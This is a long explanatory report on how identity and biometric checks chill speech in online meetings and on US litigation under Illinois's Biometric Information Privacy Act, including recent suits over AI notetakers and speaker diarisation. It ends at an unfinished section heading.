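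The dip was also brief, with searches returning to their normal pace after a few months, according to Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified*. Lawfare's *Mining Big Data for Public Opinion on NSA* found in the same kind of search data that public interest in the NSA itself also spiked and then quickly tailed off. People may stop being careful once a subject leaves the news.

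Sceptics have other grounds for doubt. Schauer admitted that his theory's behavioural assumptions were most likely unprovable. Research on the "privacy paradox" finds that people who say they care about privacy still give away their data, and Penney cites an experiment by Hermstrüwer and Dickert in which the risk of embarrassing exposure online did not inhibit participants' behaviour. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International*, decided a few months before the Snowden disclosures, the US Supreme Court dismissed as self-inflicted the costs that lawyers and journalists had incurred to avoid surveillance.

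The search and Wikipedia studies together show a real but small change in what people read when they learn about mass surveillance. But mass surveillance may be a poor model for identity checks. Tucker and Marthews, in *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* (2017), explain why many people expect mass surveillance to matter less than older kinds of watching. A driver who passes a parked police car may think the police are interested in him, while a program that collects everyone's data singles out no one. A check that asks one person to hold up her phone and turn her head is much more like the police car, because it is directed at her.

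Penney found some evidence that threats put people off more when they are personal. In *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online* (2017), he asked internet users how they would react to several hypothetical situations. They said a new law on online speech would put them off least, monitoring by the government or an internet company would put them off more, and a legal notice addressed to them personally would put them off most. In his 2022 article, Penney turned these answers into what he calls the chilling effects curve, which rises as the threat becomes more personal.

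The curve is a quadratic fitted to three situations. A quadratic can always pass exactly through three averages, so the fit doesn't show whether the relationship holds elsewhere. A legal notice is also both more personal and more threatening than a new statute, so severity rather than personalization could explain the result. Finally, participants said what they would do, which often differs from how people actually behave.

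### South Korea's real-name rule

From 2007 to 2012, South Korea required its largest websites to confirm the identity of anyone who wanted to post, much as a verified waiting room checks people before they join a meeting. The rule covered sites with more than 300,000 daily visitors, a threshold the government lowered to 100,000 in 2009. Users could still hide their names from other readers by using a nickname, but the site knew who they were and the authorities could ask for that information. The government wanted to curb abuse, which had become a national concern after online harassment of celebrities.

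Malicious comments fell only slightly, from 13.9% of the total before the rule to 13.0% a year later, according to the country's communications regulator. Daegon Cho and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, who analysed posts directly, found a larger effect, with swearing and similar behaviour falling by as much as 30% overall. The change came mainly from people who posted only once or twice, while heavy posters barely altered their behaviour.

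This may be the most useful result in the Korean evidence for verified meetings. If occasional speakers react most, an identity check would mainly affect people who speak up once a year. But the study measured swearing, and people who stop swearing may still say what they think.

On 23 August 2012 South Korea's Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the identity-check rule. The judges found no clear evidence that it had reduced illegal posts, and noted that users had moved to foreign sites that did not have to comply. In 2009 YouTube had turned off uploads and comments on its Korean site rather than verify users, though Koreans could get around this by changing their country setting. The court also held that the rule restricted anonymous speech and made it harder for foreigners without a Korean registration number to take part. It was concerned about leaks too. A year earlier, hackers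 had stolen the details of about 35 million users of two Korean services.

### Going silent and going elsewhere

When the number of posts falls on a site that verifies identity, some people have stopped talking and others have moved to a place without checks. Those who stop are no longer heard and everyone else loses what they knew, while those who move can still speak, but the check has failed. People did both after the Snowden disclosures. In a 2015 Pew survey, reported by Strategic Study India (2016), 13% said they avoided certain terms online, and 14% said they were having more conversations face to face.

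The clearest measurement of people moving comes from American laws that make pornography sites check visitors' ages, usually with an identity document or a face scan. David Lang and colleagues (2025) used Google search data and a method called synthetic control. For each state that passed a law, they built a weighted mixture of states without one whose earlier searches had followed the same path, and used the mixture to estimate what would have happened without the law. They had registered their analysis plan in advance, which guards against picking the most striking result afterwards. Three months after the laws took effect:

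- searches for the largest site that complied had fallen by 51%;
- searches for the largest site that did not comply had risen by 48.1%;
- searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be somewhere else, had risen by 23.6%.

Much of the audience apparently went elsewhere, but the search figures do not show how many people gave up. The two sites started with different numbers of searches, so a percentage change for one cannot be offset against a percentage change for the other. People using a VPN also drop out of their own state's search data. And Pornhub, the site that complied, did so in most of these states by blocking all visitors, so many people were never offered a check.

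Britain has required strict age checks for online pornography since 25 July 2025. Ofcom, the regulator, estimated that daily VPN users rose from about 650,000 before the change to more than 1.4 million in mid-August, then fell to around 900,000 by November. Visits to pornography sites dropped by almost a third in the first three months. Unlike the American searches, these figures cover several months. Some users may have accepted the checks, found sites without them, or stopped looking for pornography.

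Australia's December 2025 law involves larger numbers but tells us less about chilling effects. According to the government, platforms had removed access to about 4.7 million accounts by mid-January 2026 because their holders appeared to be under 16. Those people lost access because of the law rather than choosing to hold back. A better test would be to count the adults who left when a platform asked them to prove their age.

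In all these cases, people would be embarrassed to have their names linked to what they were doing, and they could switch to a substitute in a few clicks. Neither is true of many verified meetings. An employee who dislikes the identity check on her company's weekly call has no substitute for that call, so she is more likely to comply and say less.

### Domestic workers in Jordan

Interviews about smart homes in Jordan give some idea of how people act when they can neither avoid cameras nor easily leave. *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (Albayaydh, Flechais and Zhao, 2026) compares 30 interviews from 2022 with 28 from 2025. Participants included households, officials, activists and domestic workers such as maids and nurses. Most domestic workers there are migrant women whose residence permits depend on their employers, and they can't change jobs or leave the country without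 the employer's written approval.

In 2022 workers were uncomfortable with the cameras, and some tried to question or negotiate them. By 2025 there were more devices in more rooms, and objections had become less visible. Workers said they adjusted their behaviour to what they thought their employers wanted and avoided movements that someone watching might misread. "You start acting for the camera, not just doing your job," one said. An activist thought this apparent acceptance was a way of surviving, because workers could not risk the consequences of refusing.

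Jordan passed a data protection law in 2023, between the two rounds of interviews. The law made people more aware of privacy, but it did not clearly cover private homes, and some employers took this as permission to use cameras there. "The law does not say we cannot use cameras," one told the interviewer. Employers had mostly cited safety to justify the cameras in 2022, and in 2025 they also cited the law.

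The evidence for a change over time is thin. Only seven domestic workers took part in 2025, and four of them had also taken part in 2022. The worker who described acting for the camera was not one of those four, so there is no earlier interview with her to compare. The one who said "I cannot say anything" was a Jordanian man working part-time as a nurse, who did not need an employer's permission to stay in the country. His remark suggests that depending on a wage may be enough to keep a worker from speaking freely, though one interview cannot establish that.

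Both accounts of chilling fit these interviews. The workers faced serious consequences if they objected, and they also adjusted their behavior to suit an imagined observer even when nobody had complained. If other workers behave similarly, an employer who hears fewer objections to face checks each year cannot conclude that staff have come to accept them.

### Where a name matters most

Some services, such as HIV testing, depend on people being able to come without giving a name. In the 1980s, public clinics in Oregon took clients' names and kept them confidential. When the state began to offer anonymous tests as well, demand rose by about half, and it more than doubled among gay and bisexual men (Fehrs et al., *The Lancet*, 1988). Growing public worry about AIDS probably explains some of the increase. Still, many people seem to have come only once they no longer had to trust the clinics to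 keep their names secret.

Members of an addiction or domestic abuse support group that meets on a platform with verification are in the same position as the earlier Oregon clients. The organisers may promise, perhaps truthfully, that nobody will see the data, but a person deciding whether to join has to consider what would happen if someone did. She may also fear that an abusive partner could see a notification about the check on a shared phone.

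Courts and legislators have long assumed that exposure keeps people away from groups. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the US Supreme Court refused to let the state obtain the civil rights organisation's membership list, after evidence that members had lost jobs and received threats when their names came out. Under American labour law, employers may not spy on union organising or even give workers the impression that they are being spied on. A union meeting on the employer's video account, with a log of who passed a face check and when, could easily give that impression.

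Whistleblowing is harder, because the recipient needs some assurance that a report is genuine. A hotline that accepts anybody can fill up with invented complaints, and AI now lets one person write hundreds of plausible ones. But the reporter usually risks more than the people in the other examples, since an employer can often work out who knew the facts. A personhood credential would stop mass-produced reports without exposing her, but it could also deter her if she didn't believe that. The Wikipedia readers of 2013 reacted to what they had learned about surveillance, though the surveillance itself was no greater in June than in May.

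### What to expect from verified meetings

None of these studies observed people in a verified meeting, so what follows is inferred from related cases. According to Chen, Penney attributes chilling effects to observation, uncertainty, personalisation, and the power of whoever is watching. Identity checks vary widely in how many of these they involve.

Identity checks should change behaviour least in ordinary team meetings, where colleagues already know who is speaking. A badge that confirms it hardly alters the chance of being punished for an unpopular remark. A selfie before a large payment is personal, but it is brief and the employee knows its purpose. A detector that analyses everybody's voice throughout a meeting involves more observation, and participants may not know what the vendor keeps. If they speak more cautiously, it is likely because they suspect someone is recording them, and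 clearly telling them that nobody is recording would probably help more than a better algorithm.

The effect should be largest where a check turns an unnamed participant into a named one, as in an open support group, a staff forum that takes anonymous questions or a first meeting about forming a union. In these settings, the chance that someone can trace a remark to the speaker rises from near zero to near one. Judging by Stoycheff's experiment and the Korean data, people with minority opinions and people who seldom speak would probably hold back most. In Penney's 2017 survey, younger people and women were also more likely to hold back, and they were less likely to take steps to defend themselves.

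Checks could also make some people speak more freely. The same survey suggested that laws against cyberbullying might make women more willing to share things online. Members of a support group that has had intruders with fake faces might likewise talk more openly once they know that everyone present is a real person. That benefit comes from keeping impostors out and does not require members to know each other's names or a company to store them.

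Staff who want to speak candidly may move from verified meetings to private messaging groups, where nobody checks identities. Organisations that measure only what happens in the meetings could miss this shift. It could also leave staff more used to taking instructions on unverified channels, a risk because the Arup fraud moved from a video meeting to instant messages.

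## What have US courts decided about biometric checks?

Much of what US courts have decided about biometric checks concerns one state's statute, the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (BIPA, 2008), because it lets individuals sue and most American biometric laws do not. Legislators passed it partly because they found that many people avoided transactions that used biometrics. The Act opens with that finding and another, that a person whose biometric data leaks has no recourse, since she can replace a social security number but not a fingerprint.

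### What BIPA requires

Suppose the new employee verifying herself from home lives in Illinois. Before a company collects her biometric data, it must:

- tell her in writing that it is collecting or storing the data;
- tell her in writing the specific purpose, and how long it will collect, store and use the data;
- get a written release from her.

Any company that holds biometric data must publish a retention policy. The company must destroy the data once the original purpose is met or within three years of the person's last interaction with it, whichever comes first. It can't sell the data or otherwise profit from it. It can disclose the data only if the person consents, the disclosure completes a financial transaction they asked for, or a law, warrant or subpoena requires it. It must protect the data with the care that is reasonable in its industry.

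The Act covers iris and retina scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, scans of hand or face geometry, and information based on any of these that a company uses to identify someone. It excludes photographs, including passport photos, but generally covers face templates computed from them, even though a photo is more useful to an impersonator than a template.

A person who wins can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or her actual losses if they are greater. The court can also make the company pay her legal fees and order it to change its conduct.

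The Act requires employers to give notice and get permission, but not to show that they need the check. They can make signing the written release a condition of employment. If the notice properly describes the purpose and duration, the same release can cover one scan a year or one a minute. Since August 2024, an electronic signature has been enough.

Only the state attorney general can enforce the biometric statutes in Texas and Washington, so individuals can't sue under them. A later Washington law on health data also covers biometrics and does allow private suits. Colorado has required employers to get consent for biometric collection since July 2025, but only officials can enforce the rule. National Law Review's *2025 Year-In-Review* (2025) reports that Texas settled with Google for $1.375 billion over alleged breaches of other laws and its biometric law, which carries penalties of $25,000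 per violation.

New York City lets customers sue businesses over biometric data. In December 2025 a federal judge dismissed one such claim because the plaintiff alleged that the company had used biometric information but not that it had sold it.

### Rosenbach v. Six Flags

For its first decade, BIPA left open whether people could sue a company for breaking the rules if the violation had not harmed them. The test case involved Alexander Rosenbach, who was 14 when staff at the Six Flags Great America theme park scanned his thumb for a season pass during a school trip. His mother sued because nobody had given the family written notice or asked for a release. She did not allege that anyone had stolen or misused the thumbprint.

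In January 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Stacy Rosenbach could proceed with her suit against Six Flags under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA). The Act lets any person "aggrieved" by a violation sue, and the court held that losing control over one's biometric data without the required notice and consent was a real injury in itself. It also reasoned that the legislature wanted companies to comply before a leak, when the harm was still preventable. Lawyers have filed well over a thousand BIPA suits since.

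Federal courts are stricter about who can sue, because the US Constitution limits them to disputes over concrete injuries. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, lets people sue over a missing release but not over a company's failure to publish a retention policy. Someone whose only complaint is the unpublished policy has to sue in state court.

### From every scan to one recovery

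Latrina Cothron managed a White Castle restaurant, where she had to scan her fingerprint to see her pay stubs and use the computer. White Castle argued that any violation had happened at her first scan after BIPA took effect, so she had sued too late. In February 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court rejected that defence 4–3, holding that a new claim arises with every scan and every transmission of the data. In another case that month, the court gave plaintiffs five years to sue.

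The ruling on time limits also affected damages. If each scan was a violation, a worker who clocked in and out every day might claim $1,000 or $5,000 per scan. *Steps For Employers After 7th Circ. BIPA Retroactivity Ruling* (Duffy, Ortiz and Moore, 2026) reports that damages in White Castle's case were estimated at more than $17 billion. The majority acknowledged the problem and said that trial judges had discretion over damages and that the legislature had shown no intention of letting an award destroy a business. It invited the legislature to clarify its intentions.

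The legislature did so in August 2024. Under the amendment, a company that repeatedly collects the same biometric from the same person by the same method commits a single violation of the notice-and-release rule, for which that person gets "at most, one recovery". The same limit applies when a company repeatedly discloses the data to the same recipient.

The amendment did not specify whether it covered lawsuits already in progress. Reginald Clay, a truck driver, had sued Union Pacific for making him scan his fingerprints whenever he entered or left its sites. He counted about 1,500 scans, which at $5,000 each came to $7.5 million. If the amendment applied, he could get at most $5,000 in total. In one of the two cases heard with his, the trial judge thought the old rule could put the defendants out of business, according to Charfoos, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *7th Circuit Confirms BIPA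 Amendment Has Retroactive Application*.

On 1 April 2026 the Seventh Circuit ruled for the companies in all three cases. Illinois courts apply a new law to pending cases if it changes procedure or remedies, but not if it changes people's rights and duties. The judges noted that the legislature had amended only BIPA's section on damages, not the duties it imposes. Clay's side argued that the amendment took away money already owed for past conduct. The court answered that damages under BIPA had always been discretionary, so plaintiffs had never been guaranteed any particular sum (Sidley, *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively*, 2026). It also read the White Castle decision as settling when claims arise, not how many awards a person can collect.

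Illinois state courts can disagree with the Seventh Circuit's decision in Clay, which only predicted how the Illinois Supreme Court would rule. According to Thompson Coburn's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively*, no state appellate court had addressed retroactivity when Clay came out. In late June, Duffy and colleagues still considered the question open in the state courts.

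Because of Clay, cases may move to state courts, which the decision does not bind. Federal courts can hear many of these suits only if more than $75,000 is at stake for an individual or more than $5 million for a class, and calculating damages per person instead of per scan pushes some claims below those thresholds. John Gregg, one of the other plaintiffs, had about 700 scans, but his claim fell under $75,000 when his trial judge first applied the amendment in 2024.

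The disagreement matters only for scans before August 2024. Claims over those scans must be filed within five years, so the deadline for the last of them is August 2029.

### What the second scan now costs

Suppose an employer scans 100 employees four times a day for 250 working days without getting releases. That makes

$$100 \times 4 \times 250 = 100{,}000 \text{ scans}$$

The employer could have owed $100 million for the year at $1,000 a scan, but it owes $100,000 at $1,000 a person. The table compares that employer with one that takes a single selfie from each employee and one that runs a face check every five minutes during two hours of daily meetings. It assumes that the violations are negligent and every check counts as a biometric collection.

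| Practice, 100 employees for a year | Scans | Maximum at $1,000 per scan | Maximum at $1,000 per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| One selfie each | 100 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Four scans a day | 100,000 | $100 million | $100,000 |
| A check every five minutes in meetings | 600,000 | $600 million | $100,000 |

An employer that did not complete the required paperwork faces the same maximum damages for continuous verification as for one selfie, so the damages rule no longer gives employers a reason to check people less often.

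The old per-scan rule was a poor measure of harm, though. Clay's 1,500th fingerprint scan harmed him less than his first, because the company already held his template. The rule also didn't necessarily make employers scan less, since getting everyone to sign a release was an easier way to avoid liability. Some burdens do grow with frequency, including the chance of a false rejection and the amount of footage a vendor may keep. BIPA never set damages for these burdens directly, and a firm with signed releases owed nothing for them even under the per-scan rule.

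Even with the cap, a complicated monitoring system could lead to several claims per person. Duffy and colleagues point out that different collection methods and different recipients may create separate liability. Suppose a meeting tool collects both face geometry and voiceprints, and the employer passes both to a vendor and to the vendor's cloud host. Without valid consent, a plaintiff could try to claim for two collections and four disclosures, or $6,000 per employee at the negligent rate. The amendment also does not expressly cap claims over retention policies, profiting from data or poor security. A firm can now reduce its exposure by sending the data to fewer companies, which also protects the people it checks.

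### Voice checks by banks and brokers

BIPA does not apply to financial institutions subject to the privacy rules in the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999. In 2026 two federal appeals courts extended that exemption to companies that authenticate callers on a financial firm's behalf.

The Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, ruled first, in May. Illinois residents had phoned John Hancock, a financial services company, about their retirement accounts. Amazon's call-centre service routed the calls, and Pindrop checked the callers' voiceprints. The callers said nobody had asked for their consent. In August the Seventh Circuit decided a similar case, in which Norma Cisneros, a customer of the brokerage Charles Schwab, sued Nuance, Schwab's voice-authentication vendor.

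In both cases, the court relied on the federal definition of a financial institution, which BIPA borrows. That definition covers businesses engaged in activities that the Federal Reserve considers closely related to banking, and a Federal Reserve regulation lists "authenticating the identity of persons conducting financial and nonfinancial transactions" among them. A vendor that verifies a brokerage's customers is therefore a financial institution under BIPA, even if it does not lend money.

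The Seventh Circuit's opinion, reproduced in Law.co's *Norma Cisneros v. Nuance Communications, Inc* (2026), exempts Nuance to the extent that it authenticates Schwab's customers in financial transactions. The court did not go as far as a literal reading of "and nonfinancial," which might exempt a verification vendor wherever it works. Pindrop also sells deepfake detection for Zoom meetings, and on the court's reasoning, its use in a furniture maker's staff meeting would presumably fall outside the exemption.

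In 2020, a federal court in Illinois refused, at an early stage of the case, to treat a company that ran a fingerprint system for another firm's employees as a financial institution exempt from the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), because the company described itself as an entertainment software business. *Navigating the Financial-Institution Exemption under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act* (Lopez and Hasan, 2026) compares that case with a 2022 ruling that exempted Northwestern University because it lends money to students, even though the students were suing over software that had watched them during online exams.

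Bank customers keep some protection, since federal law requires financial institutions to send privacy notices and safeguard customer information. But that law doesn't require a written release before a vendor makes a voiceprint, and customers can't sue under it, so they depend on regulators and on the bank's contract with the vendor. Banks can reasonably be treated separately, because they face more impersonation fraud than most businesses and already have a federal supervisor. These are better reasons for letting banks use voice checks than for letting them do so without telling customers.

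The Seventh Circuit also played down the risk. The judges wrote that, as far as they could see, Nuance's stored data could be used to verify a voice but not to imitate it, and that such one-way systems were inherently secure. That may be too confident, because researchers have reconstructed faces from face templates, and a vendor may also keep the recordings it used to make the voiceprints. The remark did not affect the outcome, so later courts need not follow it.

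Amazon won for a different reason, which could matter more for remote checks. The Third Circuit held that BIPA does not apply when the conduct takes place mainly outside Illinois. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Third Circuit affirms dismissal of BIPA claims against Amazon and Pindrop* (2026), the judges were persuaded because Amazon processed the calls in Northern Virginia, Pindrop worked from Georgia and John Hancock was in Massachusetts, with only the callers in Illinois.

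Most remote verification works like that, with a person at home and a server somewhere else. If other courts agree with the Third Circuit, a vendor could avoid much of BIPA by choosing where to put its servers. They may not, though. In a 2019 case against Facebook, the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, thought it reasonable to infer that Illinois legislators meant to protect people in Illinois even when some of the activity happened elsewhere.

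### Government work

BIPA does not cover state and local agencies, or their contractors when working for them. Union Pacific, which has contracts with Chicago's commuter railway and other public bodies, argued that these contracts exempted everything it did, including scanning truck drivers. The Seventh Circuit rejected that argument on 30 September 2026, ruling that the exemption covers only what a contractor does in the course of its government work (Bilyk, 2026, *Truck drivers’ class action against Union Pacific proceeds*).

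An Illinois appellate court had reached the same conclusion in April. The defendant, a disability services organisation that used fingerprint readers to record its staff's hours, got between 60% and 73% of its revenue from a state department. Perkins Coie's *BIPA’s Government Contractor Exemption* (2026) explains that the court required the alleged violation to fall within the contracted work, but did not require the contractor to work only for the government.

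The exemption still leaves a large gap. If a state agency hires a vendor to check the faces of people claiming benefits, BIPA covers neither the agency nor the vendor's work for it. Claimants have even less choice than bank customers, since they can't take their claim to another state.

### Verdicts, settlements and cheques

*Rogers v. BNSF* was the first BIPA case to reach a jury. Richard Rogers, a truck driver, had to scan his fingerprints at the gates of BNSF's railyards. The railway said an outside contractor ran the system, but in October 2022 a Chicago jury held BNSF responsible for 45,600 reckless or intentional violations, one for each driver. At $5,000 each, that came to $228 million. In June 2023 the judge ordered a new trial on damages, because the White Castle ruling had made clear that the amount was discretionary. BNSF then settled for $75 million.

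Settlements are far more common than verdicts. Meta, Google and TikTok have together paid over $800 million in BIPA cases, according to Lopez and Hasan. Facebook's $650 million settlement over photo tagging is the largest. The last two rows of the table come from National Law Review's account of 2025. The averages are the fund divided by the number of people covered.

| Settlement | Amount | People covered | Average before legal fees |
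|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook users | $650 million | About 6.9 million | $94 |
| BNSF truck drivers | $75 million | About 46,500 | $1,600 |
| White Castle staff | $9.4 million | About 9,700 | $970 |
| People in images that a technology company analysed | $47.5 million | At least 150,000 | At most $317 |
| Illinois students using an education platform | $8.75 million | About 660,000 | $13 |

Lawyers commonly take a quarter to a third of the fund. Where people must file a claim, those who do share the rest, so they can get more than the average per class member. About 1.6 million Facebook users filed claims, and each received roughly $397.

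White Castle's settlement was less than a thousandth of the $17 billion estimate. White Castle and BNSF both settled before the 2024 amendment, when plaintiffs could still threaten to seek damages for every scan, yet each paid roughly what the law now allows per person for one or two negligent violations. The per-scan figures seem to have mattered mainly as a threat in negotiations. Lawyers still expect settlements to shrink, according to Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026), because a company that faces at most $1,000 a person will try to settle for less.

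Clearview AI, which built a face-search database from pictures on the internet, agreed to an unusual settlement that would give the people suing it the value of a 23% stake in the company, then worth about $51.75 million. A trial judge approved the settlement in 2025, partly because the start-up might run out of money before a trial. In July 2026 an appeals panel threw it out, criticising it as designed largely to keep alive the lawyers' hopes of a big payday (Bilyk, 2026, *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn’t represent everyone involved, judges say*).

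Suits continue, and National Law Review counted at least 100 new proposed class actions in 2025, though one year's count can't show whether filings are falling. Law firms also recruit thousands of people to bring near-identical arbitration claims, which can cost a company millions in fees before anyone considers the merits. Law360's *Universal Trucker Gets Class OK In Ill. Biometric Privacy Row* reports that, after Clay, a federal judge let a former employee of Universal Intermodal, another defendant in that appeal, represent a class of workers even though some of them might have signed consent forms.

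### Whether the lawsuits changed anything

BIPA suits appear to have changed companies' conduct as well as won money. In 2022 Clearview settled a separate BIPA suit by the American Civil Liberties Union and agreed to stop selling access to its face database to most private companies anywhere in the United States. In late 2021 Facebook announced that it would shut down its face recognition system and delete more than a billion templates. It cited public concern and uncertain regulation, so the Illinois case was probably one cause among several. Persona's three-year limit on keeping face data is the same as BIPA's, which suggests that vendors write their terms with the Act in mind.

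They argue more broadly that nobody can prove damage from a stolen template until years later, if ever, and that few people would hire a lawyer over a fingerprint scan. Fixed damages and class actions make such cases worth bringing. Complying also costs little, since a company mostly needs a notice, a published policy and a signature.

Businesses reply that most of these cases involve no leak, fraud or loss to anyone. The workers in the time-clock cases knew that they were pressing a finger to a reader, and companies with ordinary attendance systems faced demands that could have closed them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2026) records that the Chamber led a business coalition urging the Seventh Circuit to apply the new limit in Clay. Charfoos and colleagues suggest that firms kept products out of Illinois because of the potential damages, though they give no figures. Sony,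 for example, did not sell its robot dog Aibo there, because the toy recognises faces. When Meta began testing face recognition in 2024 to catch scam adverts that used celebrities' images, it excluded Illinois and Texas.

The Meta example is the most serious one for anyone worried about impersonation, because the tool was meant to stop it. Meta could have asked the celebrities for written releases, so the example doesn't show that BIPA makes such tools impossible. But it suggests that a company may prefer not to offer a tool in a state where consent is awkward to collect and the penalties are large.

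Courts have also begun to distinguish companies that hold biometric data from those that only supply the device. In August 2026 the Seventh Circuit upheld Samsung's win against phone and tablet users who had not plausibly alleged that Samsung had their data, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit*. However, a similar suit over face scans in Apple's Photos app is going ahead.

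For ordinary employers, Clay removes most of the risk of financial ruin but leaves the duties in place. This weakens the businesses' best argument, but it doesn't settle whether the law helps the people it covers. If White Castle had followed BIPA from the beginning, Latrina Cothron would have received a notice and signed a release, but she would still have had to scan her finger to see her pay stubs.

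## Does analysing voices and faces in a meeting require everyone's consent?

In an online meeting, one person can switch on software that analyses everyone's voice or face, and the others may not know which company made it or what it computes. BIPA requires a company to give written notice to each person whose biometric data it collects and to get a release from them. Several lawsuits now depend on whether meeting software collects such data. Most concern AI notetakers, which transcribe and summarise meetings, but deepfake detectors process the same audio, so the rulings will probably affect them too.

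### Katelin Cruz and the notetaker

On 18 November 2025 Katelin Cruz, who was in Illinois, joined an online meeting hosted by a non-profit, Western Illinois Dreamers. Her lawyers allege in *Cruz v. Fireflies.AI Corp* (Werman and Frawley, 2025) that another participant turned on the AI notetaker Fireflies through the non-profit's account. Fireflies then allegedly recorded Cruz, analysed her voice to tell her apart from the other speakers, and produced a transcript that attributed statements to her. She had no Fireflies account and had never agreed to its terms or signed a release. Her lawyers say Fireflies can notify participants that it is present but does not tell them that it collects voiceprints.

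No court has tested these allegations, and the complaint contains no direct evidence of a voiceprint. Her lawyers infer one because Fireflies' website advertises "Speaker Recognition", and they argue that software can't distinguish speakers without making a template of each voice. *What the Granola Class Action Means for Companies*, by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg (August 2026), listed the case and a second suit against Fireflies in California as live.

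### How software works out who is speaking

The disputed step is diarisation, in which software works out which speaker said what. A common method cuts the recording into snippets of a second or two. A neural network turns each snippet into a string of numbers, as in a face check. The software then groups snippets with similar numbers and labels the groups Speaker 1, Speaker 2 and so on.

Suppose three snippets produce $a = (0.8, 0.6)$, $b = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $c = (-0.6, 0.8)$. Their similarity scores are:

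$$a \cdot b = 0.96 \qquad a \cdot c = 0 \qquad b \cdot c = 0.28$$

With a threshold of 0.7, the software assigns the first two snippets to one speaker and the third to another, without identifying either person.

A bank that authenticates callers by voice computes much the same kind of numbers as diarisation does, but it compares them with a reference stored under a customer's name. Diarisation compares snippets within one recording, and this difference is the best argument that it makes no voiceprint.

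But most people want a transcript with names in it. The meeting platform can often supply them without analysing voices, because it knows which account's microphone is active. This doesn't work when several people share a microphone in a conference room. If a service keeps the numbers with the names, it can recognise the same people later, as the bank does. So two products that advertise speaker labels may deserve different legal treatment, and a participant can't tell which kind she is dealing with.

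### Microsoft Teams and Zoom

Five Illinois residents sued Microsoft in February 2026 over live transcription in Teams. They claim that Teams identifies speakers by assessing the pitch, tone and timbre of their voices (Devlin, 2026, *Microsoft Facing Class Action Lawsuit Alleging Teams Illegally Collects Voice Data*). They also claim that Microsoft stores the results as numbers and never mentions voiceprints to users (ClassAction.org, *Class Action Lawsuit Alleges Microsoft Teams Unlawfully Captures and Stores Users’ Biometric Information*). The proposed class excludes people who were using a voice profile they had chosen to enrol.

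In May, Microsoft asked the court to dismiss *Basich v. Microsoft*, arguing that its "routine transcription functions" don't create voiceprints because they are not personally identifying (Adlin, 2026, *Microsoft Says Teams Info Not 'Voiceprint' Under BIPA*). Law360's *Basich et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2026) lists no ruling on that motion.

Microsoft's argument is plausible if Teams takes names from accounts and discards the voice data after the meeting. The plaintiffs can answer that a record of who said what identifies people, wherever the names come from. The case probably depends on how the software works, which the court may not learn until Microsoft has to disclose it.

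Before suing Zoom on 25 September 2026, Ken Sheldon and Shanaya Grant say they tested whether its technology could recognise people by voice. They say they recorded a meeting with Zoom's AI Companion, then gave the audio and short unlabelled voice samples, recorded separately, to Scribe, a Zoom developer tool that they believe uses the same technology. Scribe allegedly matched each sample to the right person's speech by voice alone, according to the summary of the complaint in *Zoom collected Illinois users' voiceprints without consent* (Richards, 2026). If the test holds up, it is better evidence than an inference from advertising. It would show that the technology can recognise a person from another recording, though not that Zoom uses it that way.

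### Data that could identify someone

Federal courts in California have mostly asked whether a company could identify someone with the data. In the leading case, Clayton Zellmer had never used Facebook, but his friends had uploaded photos of him. To suggest whom to tag, Facebook computed a "face signature", a string of numbers, from each face. It compared the signature with stored templates of the uploader's friends who had enabled face recognition, then deleted it whether or not it matched.

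In *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, the trial judge ruled for Facebook because he thought it unreasonable to make a company get consent from every stranger in a photograph. The Ninth Circuit rejected that reasoning in June 2024. Judge Ryan Nelson (2024) pointed out that BIPA covers "a person's or a customer's" data, so it protects people who have no relationship with the company. On this reading, Cruz's lack of a Fireflies account does not weaken her claim.

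Zellmer still lost because the court held that BIPA covers only data that can identify a person. A Meta product manager had stated that nobody could reverse-engineer a face signature and that non-users were anonymous to the company. Zellmer showed that the signatures could predict age and gender, though Facebook's system had mistaken him for a woman. The judges replied that neither age nor gender identifies an individual.

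The result depended on what else Facebook held. Zellmer's signature could not identify him partly because the company had no template of him to compare it with, while the same kind of numbers could identify a friend who had enabled face recognition. Ferrero's comment *Identifiable to Whom?* (2025), in the University of Chicago Law Review, addresses the question this leaves open. The ruling may not last. *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit* (2024), on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that other courts don't ordinarily treat the Ninth Circuit as the leading expert on an Illinois statute, and that the Illinois Supreme Court may have to settle any disagreement.

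The same test favoured the plaintiff in *Delgado v. Meta*. An Illinois Facebook user claims that Meta made a voiceprint of her when she used audio features on Facebook and Messenger. Meta replied that it had only voice recordings and had never used them to identify her. Judge Susan Illston refused to end the case without a trial in a May 2026 decision, which she unsealed on 25 June (MLex, *Meta may be capable of identifying people based on voice recordings*, 2026). She reasoned that Meta did not need to have identified the plaintiff, because "BIPA applies if it could". According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the plaintiff had evidence that Meta could link recordings to users through their accounts and through systems that estimate likely matches. The judge also rejected Meta's argument that a voiceprint exists only if someone has formally enrolled.

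In July the judge refused Meta permission to appeal immediately, saying that *Zellmer* had already set the legal standard (MLex, *Meta fails to get quick appeal in US case over voiceprints*, 2026). The case was still going in late September.

Companies can fairly object that a loose test based on capability would turn every recording into biometric data, since anyone with the right software can make a voiceprint from a voicemail. Illston declined to say exactly when a recording becomes a voiceprint, which leaves companies unsure what the test covers. But a strict test that counted only data a company had used to identify someone would be worse for the people recorded, because the company could collect voice templates now and find a use for them later.

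A meeting guest's situation falls between Zellmer's and Delgado's. She may have no account, but she usually types her name when she joins. A notetaker that stores that name with her voice data has a way to identify her, which Facebook lacked for Zellmer.

### Otter.ai, Granola and wiretap law

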